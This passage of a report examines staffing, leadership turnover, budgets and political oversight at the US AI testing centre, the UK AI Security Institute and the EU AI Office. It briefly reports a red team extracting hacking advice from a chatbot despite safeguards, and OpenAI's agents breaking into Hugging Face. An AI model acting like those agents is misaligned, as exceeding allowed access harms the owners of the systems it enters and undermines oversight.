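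In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre a long list of new tasks, including bringing AI experts into government and monitoring progress abroad. The think tank IFP points out that the plan's recommendations do not bind agencies. No law sets out the centre's duties either, so an administration can change them without Congress's approval.

The centre's daily work changed little when it was renamed. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in mid-2026 that it was still testing advanced models and doing research, as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. A specialist who joined in 2024 to test for dangerous abilities could therefore have stayed and done much the same job.

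The latest name change probably matters even less. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Pentagon's AI office also changed its name, and its existing programmes continued.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 was a more serious change. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns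 Grow*. A national security memo from the same week covered threats from AI and named several security officials, but did not mention the centre.

The companies promised outside evaluators in September's White House accord, which added to the uncertainty. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked what role that left for government testing, a question that candidates for jobs at the centre might reasonably ask too.

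### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the centre. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Commerce officials gave a milder account in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), saying that Burns was still completing the joining process when the department decided "to move in a different direction" and selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term.

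According to both accounts, the government chose a director and replaced him within days. Anonymous officials linked the dismissal to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The timing fits the officials' explanation, but the administration has not publicly confirmed it.

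Whatever the real reason was, the early end to the appointment may discourage other candidates. Very few people have tested the most advanced models from the inside, and most of them have worked for one of a handful of companies. If a White House dispute with a former employer can end an appointment in its first week, researchers at any of those companies have to consider whether theirs will be the next one in a dispute.

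Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, NIST's new director, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates to succeed him. According to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, the department gave no other public reason. His resignation is therefore poor evidence of a disagreement. But if the official was right, the department had replaced a researcher who wanted the job with a temporary appointee.

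Raman became acting director while still running the rest of NIST. Commerce said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It still had not done so on 8 November, nearly four months later, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. An acting director can approve tests and hires but can't tell recruits who will set the centre's priorities in six months.

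### The halt in publishing results

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out the new executive order, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal. White House officials had already made the centre take down a May announcement that it would test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI. The centre continued to test models and advise other agencies in private.

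The halt in publication covered much more than results that could help an attacker find weaknesses in software, for which a pause might have made sense. Congress started asking about the halt in August, and by November the centre had still not resumed publication.

Some of the objections came from the president's own party. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that the centre had shown the relative strength of American and Chinese models and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's (Senator Budd's office, 2026). OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, also asked the administration to preserve and strengthen the centre.

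The halt could lead staff to leave the centre because researchers rely on published work to show other employers what they can do. This matters most to someone on a two-year posting, who will soon need another job. A tester whose results remain secret has to rely on references from colleagues, while a researcher at METR or the UK institute can point to a report. Public accounts contain no named example of someone who left for this reason, so the effect on staffing is an inference.

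Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the centre's work. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the UK institute had found, but none from the US centre. The centre may have found fewer weaknesses, or it may have reported some that the companies did not mention.

### How many people have left

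Most of the documented departures are of senior staff, namely Kelly, Burns and Fall. Some of the others who left, according to the Associated Press, may have done so for higher pay or because their postings had ended.

Despite the instability in its leadership, the centre was still functioning in the summer of 2026 and had kept at least one senior specialist. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety, and Transformer described its technical staff as widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington.

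The US centre's headcount has to be estimated. In July the UK institute had more than three times as many staff, and it had 100 or more technical specialists, so the US centre probably had a few dozen. Its budget suggests a similar number. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 29 people if it bought nothing else.

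Neither estimate shows whether the centre grew or shrank after 2024, or how many of its staff left. The evidence that directors were removed for political reasons is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the staff who run the tests left for those reasons.

### The budget

Congress gave the centre at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, after $10 million in each of the previous two years. The law's explanatory statement reserved at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ.

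The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government technology projects, lent the centre another $10 million to use over fiscal 2025 and 2026, bringing its working budget to about $15 million a year. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so without new money the centre would have had a third less to spend from October.

For fiscal 2027, the president asked Congress for $28 million for the centre, up from a base of $11 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*. The increase would pay for studying Chinese models and for more testing of commercial models, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats. IFP, which puts the request at $27 million, considers that roughly enough for basic evaluations and standards. It thinks the centre would need at least $84 million to do everything in the AI Action Plan.

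The table shows how many technical staff each budget could pay for at IFP's figure of $350,000 per person. These are upper limits, because the centre must also pay for computing power, contractors and managers.

| Budget | Annual amount | Most technical staff it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 29 |
| With half of the two-year loan | $15 million | 43 |
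| IFP's estimate for a limited centre | $26 million | 74 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | 80 |
| IFP's estimate for the full set of tasks | $84 million | 240 |

The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill for NIST and related agencies by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested and 14 per cent less than in 2026. Any increase for the centre would therefore have to come at the expense of other laboratories.

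Neither the full House nor the Senate had acted on the bill by the end of May, according to fedbudgetguy in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. In November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, which suggests that the centre had not received the increase. A separate bill would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year, but would not itself provide the money.

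The Associated Press calculated that the UK institute's annual budget is about eight times the centre's, while Transformer put it at almost six times. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer counted the American loan, and both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Even if Congress met the president's request in full, the UK institute would have about three times as much as the centre, not counting the extra £120 million the British government promised it in October.

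Funding affects staffing even where the salary scale is fixed. A centre that doesn't know whether it will have $10 million or $28 million next year can't safely offer 40 people four-year posts. It also has less computing power to offer, which matters to researchers used to working at a large AI company.

### Closer to the White House

Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with Commerce. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to an article in The Information summarised by CNA. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that centre staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre formally remained part of Commerce.

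A White House official said the move was needed because of poor coordination with Commerce, and the events of June partly support this. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government's export restrictions led the company to shut off Mythos and Fable. Transformer concluded that these tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders. Specialists who work alongside those officials might at least have their views considered.

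The White House could also help the centre get more money. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". But the administration prepared its $28 million request before Anthropic released Mythos in April, so the new reporting line did not prompt it. No other increase had followed by early November.

Critics fear that political staff could tone down or hide findings that embarrass the president or a favoured company. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but Cairncross helped to order the halt in publication, which is evidence of control over what the public sees. In November his office declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the government's voluntary testing scheme, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses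 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The UK institute still publishes research even though its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the British prime minister on AI, so access to a head of government does not have to mean secrecy. The American arrangement would be easier to defend if the centre could decide what to publish, except for details that would help an attacker. So far, the centre's access has clearly made it less open, and most of the hoped-for gains in influence and money have not materialised.

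The move also ties the centre's senior staff to offices that are losing people. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks had left as Trump's AI adviser earlier in the year and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Cairncross was clashing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over AI at the time. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) reported that morale had fallen seriously in Cairncross's office, partly because officials and companies had doubts about its handling of AI and cybersecurity. Two of the office's policy officials had recently left, one for OpenAI.

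Cairncross left in November, within six weeks of the report that centre officials would answer to him. A person familiar with the change said Trump supported firing him for lacking the right credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Official Abruptly Ditches White House* repeats a different account from Axios, that he did not want to serve another two years. His successor is Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

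By then Trump had also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. Staff at the centre could therefore have to answer to an acting director at NIST, two White House offices and Clayton. At least three of these four took on those roles after June.

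## Growth, workload and senior departures at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had far more money than the US centre, which has had a small budget, a quick succession of directors and orders to stop publishing. AISI has also been free to publish and has had the support of three prime ministers. Yet secure funding and political backing have not been enough to keep most of its early leaders in their full-time posts, and the Financial Times has reported burnout among the staff.

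### Budget and headcount

AISI grew out of a taskforce that received an initial £100 million in 2023, and by mid-2026 it had £66 million a financial year. A New York Times article, which Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic in 2026, put the government's support at £360 million. That is about five and a half times the annual figure, so it is presumably a total for several years.

The government promised AISI another £120 million on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, although in the same announcement it gave the AI Economics Institute £23 million "over the next three years". The table shows how AISI's funding would vary with the period, assuming that it keeps its existing £66 million and receives the new money in equal amounts.

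| Period for the £120 million | Extra per year | Annual budget | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £186 million | 182% |
| Two years | £60 million | £126 million | 91% |
| Three years | £40 million | £106 million | 61% |
| Four years | £30 million | £96 million | 45% |

A larger budget will not necessarily raise pay. A researcher on £110,000 costs AISI about £128,000 a year with pension contributions, so 100 of them would cost £12.8 million, less than a fifth of the existing budget. Raising each researcher's technical allowance by £20,000 would add only £2 million. AISI could probably have afforded that already, which suggests that government pay controls limit what it pays more than its budget does.

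The size of the workforce is less clear than the budget. AISI counts "over 100 technical staff" and says it is growing quickly, but it has used much the same figure on several undated pages. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which hired one of AISI's strategists in October 2026, wrote that AISI had grown from "dozens to hundreds of staff" in the previous two years. The larger number presumably includes policy, strategy and operations staff. Neither source gives the number of departures in that period, so they can't be used to calculate a turnover rate.

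### A start-up inside the civil service

AISI describes itself as a start-up within government, and its hiring is the clearest example. According to AISI's careers page, technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. AISI doesn't require candidates to answer in the rigid "situation, task, action, result" format common in civil service interviews. It can also sponsor visas for technical staff, while its other recruits must meet the usual civil service nationality rules.

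AISI researchers can publish, work with outside teams and pursue ideas that have no commercial use. They get five training days a year and money for conferences. AISI also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which matters to researchers who might otherwise need a company's computers for their experiments.

The government brought in outsiders to run the institute too. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair, and several research leaders came from AI companies and universities. Career officials worked alongside them, so a researcher from Google DeepMind, for example, had help learning how to get decisions from ministers.

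AISI's access to unreleased models may be its biggest attraction. Most academics can study a model only after its release, when many people may already be using it. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that had received it for safety testing, and it published results six days later. AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from a recent version of ChatGPT despite its safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the weaknesses it finds and report back.

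Before leaving Google DeepMind for AISI, Geoffrey Irving asked many people for advice. In a 2024 essay about the decision, he recalls that all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He expected to have more influence there because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he called the job his favourite to date. He also wrote that friction with the rest of government had lessened in many ways, because people who get results by doing things differently tend to receive more freedom.

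Both essays encourage readers to apply for jobs, so they are not neutral evidence, but Irving wrote the second after deciding to leave, when he had less need to justify working there. AISI's careers page also quotes praise for the institute from Irving and from Yarin Gal, a research director, and now describes both as former staff.

The government can't guarantee the access that helps attract such people. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A government spokesperson said AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. This response did not settle whether Anthropic had withheld the model. If other companies withheld their models, AISI would lose access that a larger budget could not replace.

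### Changes at the top

The AI Security Institute's *AISI Team*, an early staff list, names six leaders. It includes Irving, who started in April 2024, and uses the name that AISI dropped in February 2025, so it dates from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025.

| Leader | Role on the early list | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Director | Became interim director general for AI in the parent department in 2025 |
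| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Gave up her full-time role in September 2026 and became vice-chair |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director | Became chief scientist, then left in 2026 to start a nonprofit |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Left the post |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Still in the post under Ilott's successor |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Still chair in July 2026 |

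Four of the six left their posts in roughly two years. By the formula used earlier for a cohort of staff, that is turnover of about 42 per cent a year. But six people are too few for a reliable rate, and the figure treats Ilott's promotion as a departure from government.

Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported in October 2025 that Adam Beaumont had replaced Ilott the month before. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a further step towards security and away from safety. Such a shift could make AISI less attractive to alignment researchers, but neither Irving nor Leung gave it as a reason for leaving.

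Beaumont returned to GCHQ after about 11 months. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped to set up AISI, became director in August 2026, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. Burnikell had worked on safety in the original taskforce and later ran AISI's research and testing teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. His promotion kept some of the institute's experience in its leadership while other leaders were leaving. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* nevertheless presents both appointees as joining the organisation.

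Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and began dividing her week between Downing Street and AISI (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). For the next 13 months, her second role gave AISI a direct route to the prime minister but left her less time for the institute.

Jade Leung left her two full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of AISI and took on an advisory role with the government's AI Taskforce and a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. AISI can still ask for her advice, but someone else has to manage its day-to-day technical work.

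Some less prominent people have also left. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of AISI's creators, left the civil service in 2024 after two years. Brigit Goebelbecker, the strategist CAIF hired, had spent two years working with AISI's executives on managing its growth. Antony Declercq, who had led government work on designing institutions to regulate AI security, moved to the research organisation RAND Europe, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*.

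AISI has therefore had three directors in three years, almost as much turnover as the US centre, though the causes look quite different. Ilott was promoted, Beaumont was only an interim director, and there is no sign that ministers forced either out. But people who leave government often give reasons that won't embarrass anyone, so the official announcements can't rule out exhaustion or disagreement.

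### The move to the Cabinet Office

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI since its creation. He moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. AI strategy also went there, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now attends cabinet.

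Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from Hogarth, AISI's chair, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. It also cites an estimate from the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million to set up and much more in lost productivity. AISI's researchers may have noticed less disruption than most, because the institute moved as a whole. The greater danger for them is that new managers might tighten its special rules on pay and hiring.

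The move has brought AISI closer to the prime minister, and there is no public evidence that anyone left because of it. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could soon advance faster than people's ability to control them, citing advice from AISI (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). At his request, AISI published a letter about the risks, signed by its directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

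Burnham's support also creates more work for the institute. He offered AISI's expertise to other countries and its testing to AI companies, and promised that it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants AI safety to be the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that louder calls for regulation have put the institute in a delicate position, since it has to advise ministers on the dangers while staying on good terms with the companies that lend it their models.

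### Irving and the alignment team

Irving announced in May 2026 that he would leave AISI for family reasons and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He had mixed feelings about leaving and planned to stay on as an adviser. He also invited experienced research directors to apply for his job.

At first he spent about 80 per cent of his time on safety cases. Two years later, he spent 20 per cent on alignment and divided the rest among most of AISI's research teams, particularly those working on catastrophic risks. He also took part in meetings where machine learning experts, lawyers and officials worked out how the government should deal with AI. A new chief scientist could take over his research fairly quickly, but would need longer to build the same relationships.

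The nonprofit he founded, first named Sequent and now Resolution, has seven founders, including Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team. Resolution said that more AISI researchers would join them. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. AISI therefore lost its chief scientist and some of the people who knew that programme best.

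The other four founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. AISI's alignment team had already worked with Timaeus. The two groups thought their ideas fitted together, because Timaeus studied when training most influences a model's behaviour and the AISI team studied what behaviour to aim for. The collaboration helped their research, but it also meant that AISI's staff already had colleagues outside government.

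Irving moved to California for family reasons, but these don't explain why several colleagues joined him. Resolution's launch announcement suggests some professional motives. The founders believed that AI could soon do much of the work in alignment research, and that using it well would take more computing power and engineering than a small organisation could manage. They also wanted specialists in different theories to talk every day rather than every six months. With $160 million from Coefficient Giving, Resolution could offer both the resources and the daily contact. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds that Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares AI companies offer.

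Resolution hoped to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It had nearly 30 after its first couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, including people who came from Timaeus when the two organisations merged. Its main office is in Berkeley, but it lets some researchers work from London, so joining it did not always mean leaving Britain.

This is a real loss for the British government, though losing a similar number of model testers might have been worse. Irving points out that some of AISI's work is valuable because the institute is part of the government, and some because talented people do it independently. Testing whether an unreleased model can help with a cyber attack belongs mainly to the first group, since the tests may draw on secret information and ministers need the results quickly. Most theoretical work on alignment belongs to the second group, and Resolution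 plans to publish openly by default, so British officials can still read much of what their former colleagues discover.

Whether the field gains depends on how much more the researchers achieve at Resolution and on who replaces them at AISI. For example, if five people leave AISI and each becomes 50 per cent more productive, the field gains the equivalent of two and a half researchers, while AISI loses five. If AISI then hires five people from outside AI safety who eventually become as good as those who left, the field's gain rises to the equivalent of seven and a half. If it hires from other safety organisations instead, the shortage mostly moves to those organisations.

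Resolution's founders acknowledged that it may worsen this shortage, because the field has too few experienced researchers to start new organisations and Resolution may be recruiting the same people. It does not plan to hire beginners who need a lot of guidance, whereas Irving recommended AISI to people early in their careers partly because senior researchers would mentor them. Mentors who move from AISI to Resolution therefore leave fewer people to train new researchers.

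The researchers also gave up easier access to new models. AISI already receives many of the companies' newest models before release, while Resolution expects that it may need strong security before companies will share theirs. But Resolution's founders can speak more freely if they conclude that alignment is failing. They give this as a reason for not joining an AI company, but it would also be a reason to leave the civil service.

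The move was probably a gain for alignment research and a loss for the government. The loss would be more serious if AISI's alignment team could not recover. Resolution has not said how many of the team it hired, and AISI has not said how many are left.

### Stress and testing deadlines

The *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that several AISI employees had taken stress leave. A summary of the report by the Ukrainian news site Babel adds that they were receiving psychological help. Four other people told the *FT* that tight testing deadlines were affecting staff. A former employee said that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest advances, including AI's ability to design viruses unlike any in nature.

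The story relies on anonymous accounts from several people, which broadly agree. "Several" could mean three people or ten, and the share of staff they represent depends on whether AISI has 150 employees or 300. Neither Babel nor Kommersant includes a reply from the institute. The institute's sick-leave records would show whether stress had become more common as testing sped up, and comparing its teams would show whether the testers suffered most.

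The explanation about deadlines is plausible because companies, not AISI, decide when to release a model. Suppose AISI has 20 testers, who need three weeks to run a full set of tests. If a company supplies the model only two weeks before release, AISI can find ten more testers, ask the existing ones to work 50 per cent longer hours, or drop a third of the tests. Testers who believe the dropped tests could prevent a disaster will be tempted to work the longer hours.

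A strong sense of purpose can both attract people and wear them out. Irving praised AISI because everyone there took AI seriously, but a former employee told the Financial Times that the same conviction could make a workplace toxic. Both accounts can be right, and as chief scientist, Irving may have had more control over his time than a tester facing a release date.

Working at a company would not necessarily be less stressful. According to Babel, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have spoken publicly about similar strain, and some leading researchers have resigned because of it. A tester who left AISI for one of these companies would earn far more but still face the fear and the deadlines. Someone who wanted less pressure might do better in a university or on a slower research project.

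The extra £120 million could pay for more testers, so that people could rest after a difficult release while colleagues tested the next one. But experienced staff would first have to train the recruits, and Burnham has promised AISI's help to more countries and companies. Unless AISI tests fewer models or gets them earlier, its current staff may have to work harder for several months before the recruits can reduce their workload.

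## Staffing of the EU AI Office and other national institutes

The UK institute can test only the models that companies agree to share. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand access since August 2026, but it has far fewer specialists than the UK institute. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, but only 72 worked in the two units that do most of the enforcement, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

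Other counts of the safety unit differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) gives 36 and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives 37. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit therefore probably has at least 20 technical specialists, but the Commission has not given an exact number.

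The UK institute had about 90 technical staff among roughly 250 employees in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and it now has more than 100 technical staff. Even if everyone in the EU's safety unit were a technical specialist, the UK institute would have over two and a half times as many specialists.

A panel of 60 independent experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also support the AI Office's enforcement work. But the panel members have other jobs, and the office's own staff still have to run each investigation.

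### Why a regulator needs more specialists

According to Mondaq, AI Office staff can request documents from a developer they suspect has not properly tested its model, for example for its ability to help with cyber attacks. If the answers are inadequate, staff can evaluate the model themselves.

The office can also discuss the problem with the developer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and take no further action. Someone has to judge whether the promised safeguard would stop a capable attacker. If they are wrong, the Commission could close the case while the danger remains.

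A regulator has to deal with every developer the law covers, including those that don't cooperate, whereas a voluntary tester can turn down work when its staff are busy. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate implies that about 18 models exceeded the EU's computing threshold, so the AI Office's safety unit has about two people per model. On 29 August the office sent requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies, nearly one company for each member of its regulation and compliance unit.

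Reports from the public will add to the office's workload, because staff must decide which are serious enough to investigate. The office has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This might leave less prominent developers unchecked for longer.

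Extra staff would not solve all of the AI Office's problems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it was unclear whether the AI Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Brando Benifei, a leading MEP on AI, complained that Brussels learned of the break-in from a company blog. A larger team could have responded faster once it knew, but it would have needed clearer legal authority to investigate.

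### Slow growth and long vacancies

The European Commission first planned a staff of about 100 for the EU AI Office. In *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, Kroet (2024) reported that member states questioned the Commission's plan to pay for these staff by reallocating money in an existing digital budget. The office had reached that size by May 2025, according to Euronews (2025).

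| Date | Staff | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Not yet established | About 100 |
| May 2025 | 100 | 140 by the end of 2025 |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | About 35 more by the end of 2025 |
| July 2026 | 145 | About 40 contract posts during 2027 |

The September 2025 plan implied a staff of about 160 by the end of that year. Seven months after that deadline, the office was about 15 people short, although it had grown by 45 per cent since May 2025.

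Some of the most important posts stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, had to manage it as well. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. His knowledge of how the Commission works may help the unit get decisions made, but he has to rely on colleagues for technical judgements.

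Applications for lead scientific adviser at the EU AI Office closed in December 2024. The post was still vacant in September 2025, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only around the end of July 2026. The office wrote much of its guidance for developers without a lead scientific adviser or a permanent head of safety.

### Hiring and contracts

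Transformer reported in 2025 that hiring took several months and that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The latest recruitment round could take longer. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) set an application deadline of 8 September 2026 for posts that will become available during 2027, so successful applicants will start between almost four and about 15 months after the deadline.

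Candidates register in a database, which the AI Office searches when a post becomes vacant. They must know two EU languages. Those who seem suitable may have to take a multiple-choice test and attend an interview, and passing the test doesn't guarantee a job. The Commission hires specialists in breaking AI safeguards in much the same way as contract staff in other fields.

The advertised posts also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the safety unit will gain fewer than 40 technical specialists. Investigations need these other staff too. Operations staff, for example, can track deadlines and correspondence, which leaves the specialists more time for testing.

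Contracts start at one year, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total. A researcher with a permanent job must therefore give it up, and perhaps move to Brussels, for only 12 months of guaranteed work. According to the advert, the Commission may also postpone or cancel recruitment depending on the budget.

The six-year limit forces turnover even when nobody wants to leave. If 40 contract staff all stay for the full six years, an average of almost seven must leave each year, or 17 per cent. Departures would also be uneven. If the office hires all 40 in 2027, they will all reach the limit in 2033. Some could move into permanent posts before then, but only if the Commission creates those posts and the staff pass another selection.

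Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain argues that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay, according to tportal. Secure contracts might be easier to provide, because EU pay grades make it hard to pay more for rare skills.

Applicants to the AI Office must be EU citizens, so it has a smaller pool of candidates than the UK institute. Transformer also describes informal pressure to balance recruitment among the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that Europe has few suitable experts and that many of them prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

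The Commission can employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, but this can be politically difficult. In 2023 it chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist, for a senior post in competition policy. She withdrew after critics, including French President Emmanuel Macron, objected to her nationality. The AI Office might face similar objections if it hired an American to investigate American companies.

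### What Parliament wants and what the Commission has offered

Five MEPs from several political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026, warning that the AI Office's resources did not match the scale and complexity of its work. One of them, Axel Voss, had argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. In autumn 2026 he said enforcement was still not at the level he wanted.

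The Commission has defended its existing team and asked for more staff. When the MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had enough technical capacity to enforce its rules, Virkkunen pointed to the safety unit's expertise and ENISA's support. She added that once the new powers took effect, developers would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. Her reply answered the question of access better than that of staffing, because specialists still have to examine what developers provide.

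The Commission has also proposed 38 more employees for enforcement. In November 2025 it had planned to hire 53, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, though that figure included people to run a programme in which companies test AI products under supervision. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two enforcement units have 71 people combined and that about 40 more positions are expected. If the office fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people, just over half the number Voss wanted.

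The new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it on 11 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). An agreement on the overall budget does not by itself show how many people the AI Office can hire. Keeping new staff also depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, because someone who joins on a one-year contract in July 2027 will need an extension in July 2028.

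Nine governments, including those of Germany and the Netherlands, oppose the Commission's plan to add about 2,500 staff across all its departments between 2028 and 2034. Lidovky.cz's *Evropská komise by si měla utáhnout opasek* puts the cost at €1.4 billion over the seven years, an average of €80,000 per post per year. At that average, hiring 40 more people for the AI Office would cost €3.2 million a year. This is small compared with the UK institute's £66 million annual budget, but a general limit on Commission posts could still prevent the hiring.

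### Who has left the AI Office

Transformer found from LinkedIn posts that at least two people moved from the AI Office to the UK institute in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. Others, including Friederike Grosse-Holz, have moved from the UK institute to the AI Office.

These cases show that the two governments compete for some of the same people, but not how often staff leave. The Commission does not usually name junior officials, so outsiders can't track departures by comparing staff lists. Virkkunen's figure of over 40 for the safety unit was higher than the official July count of 38. A few people may have left, or the two counts may have treated trainees and temporary staff differently.

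### Other national institutes

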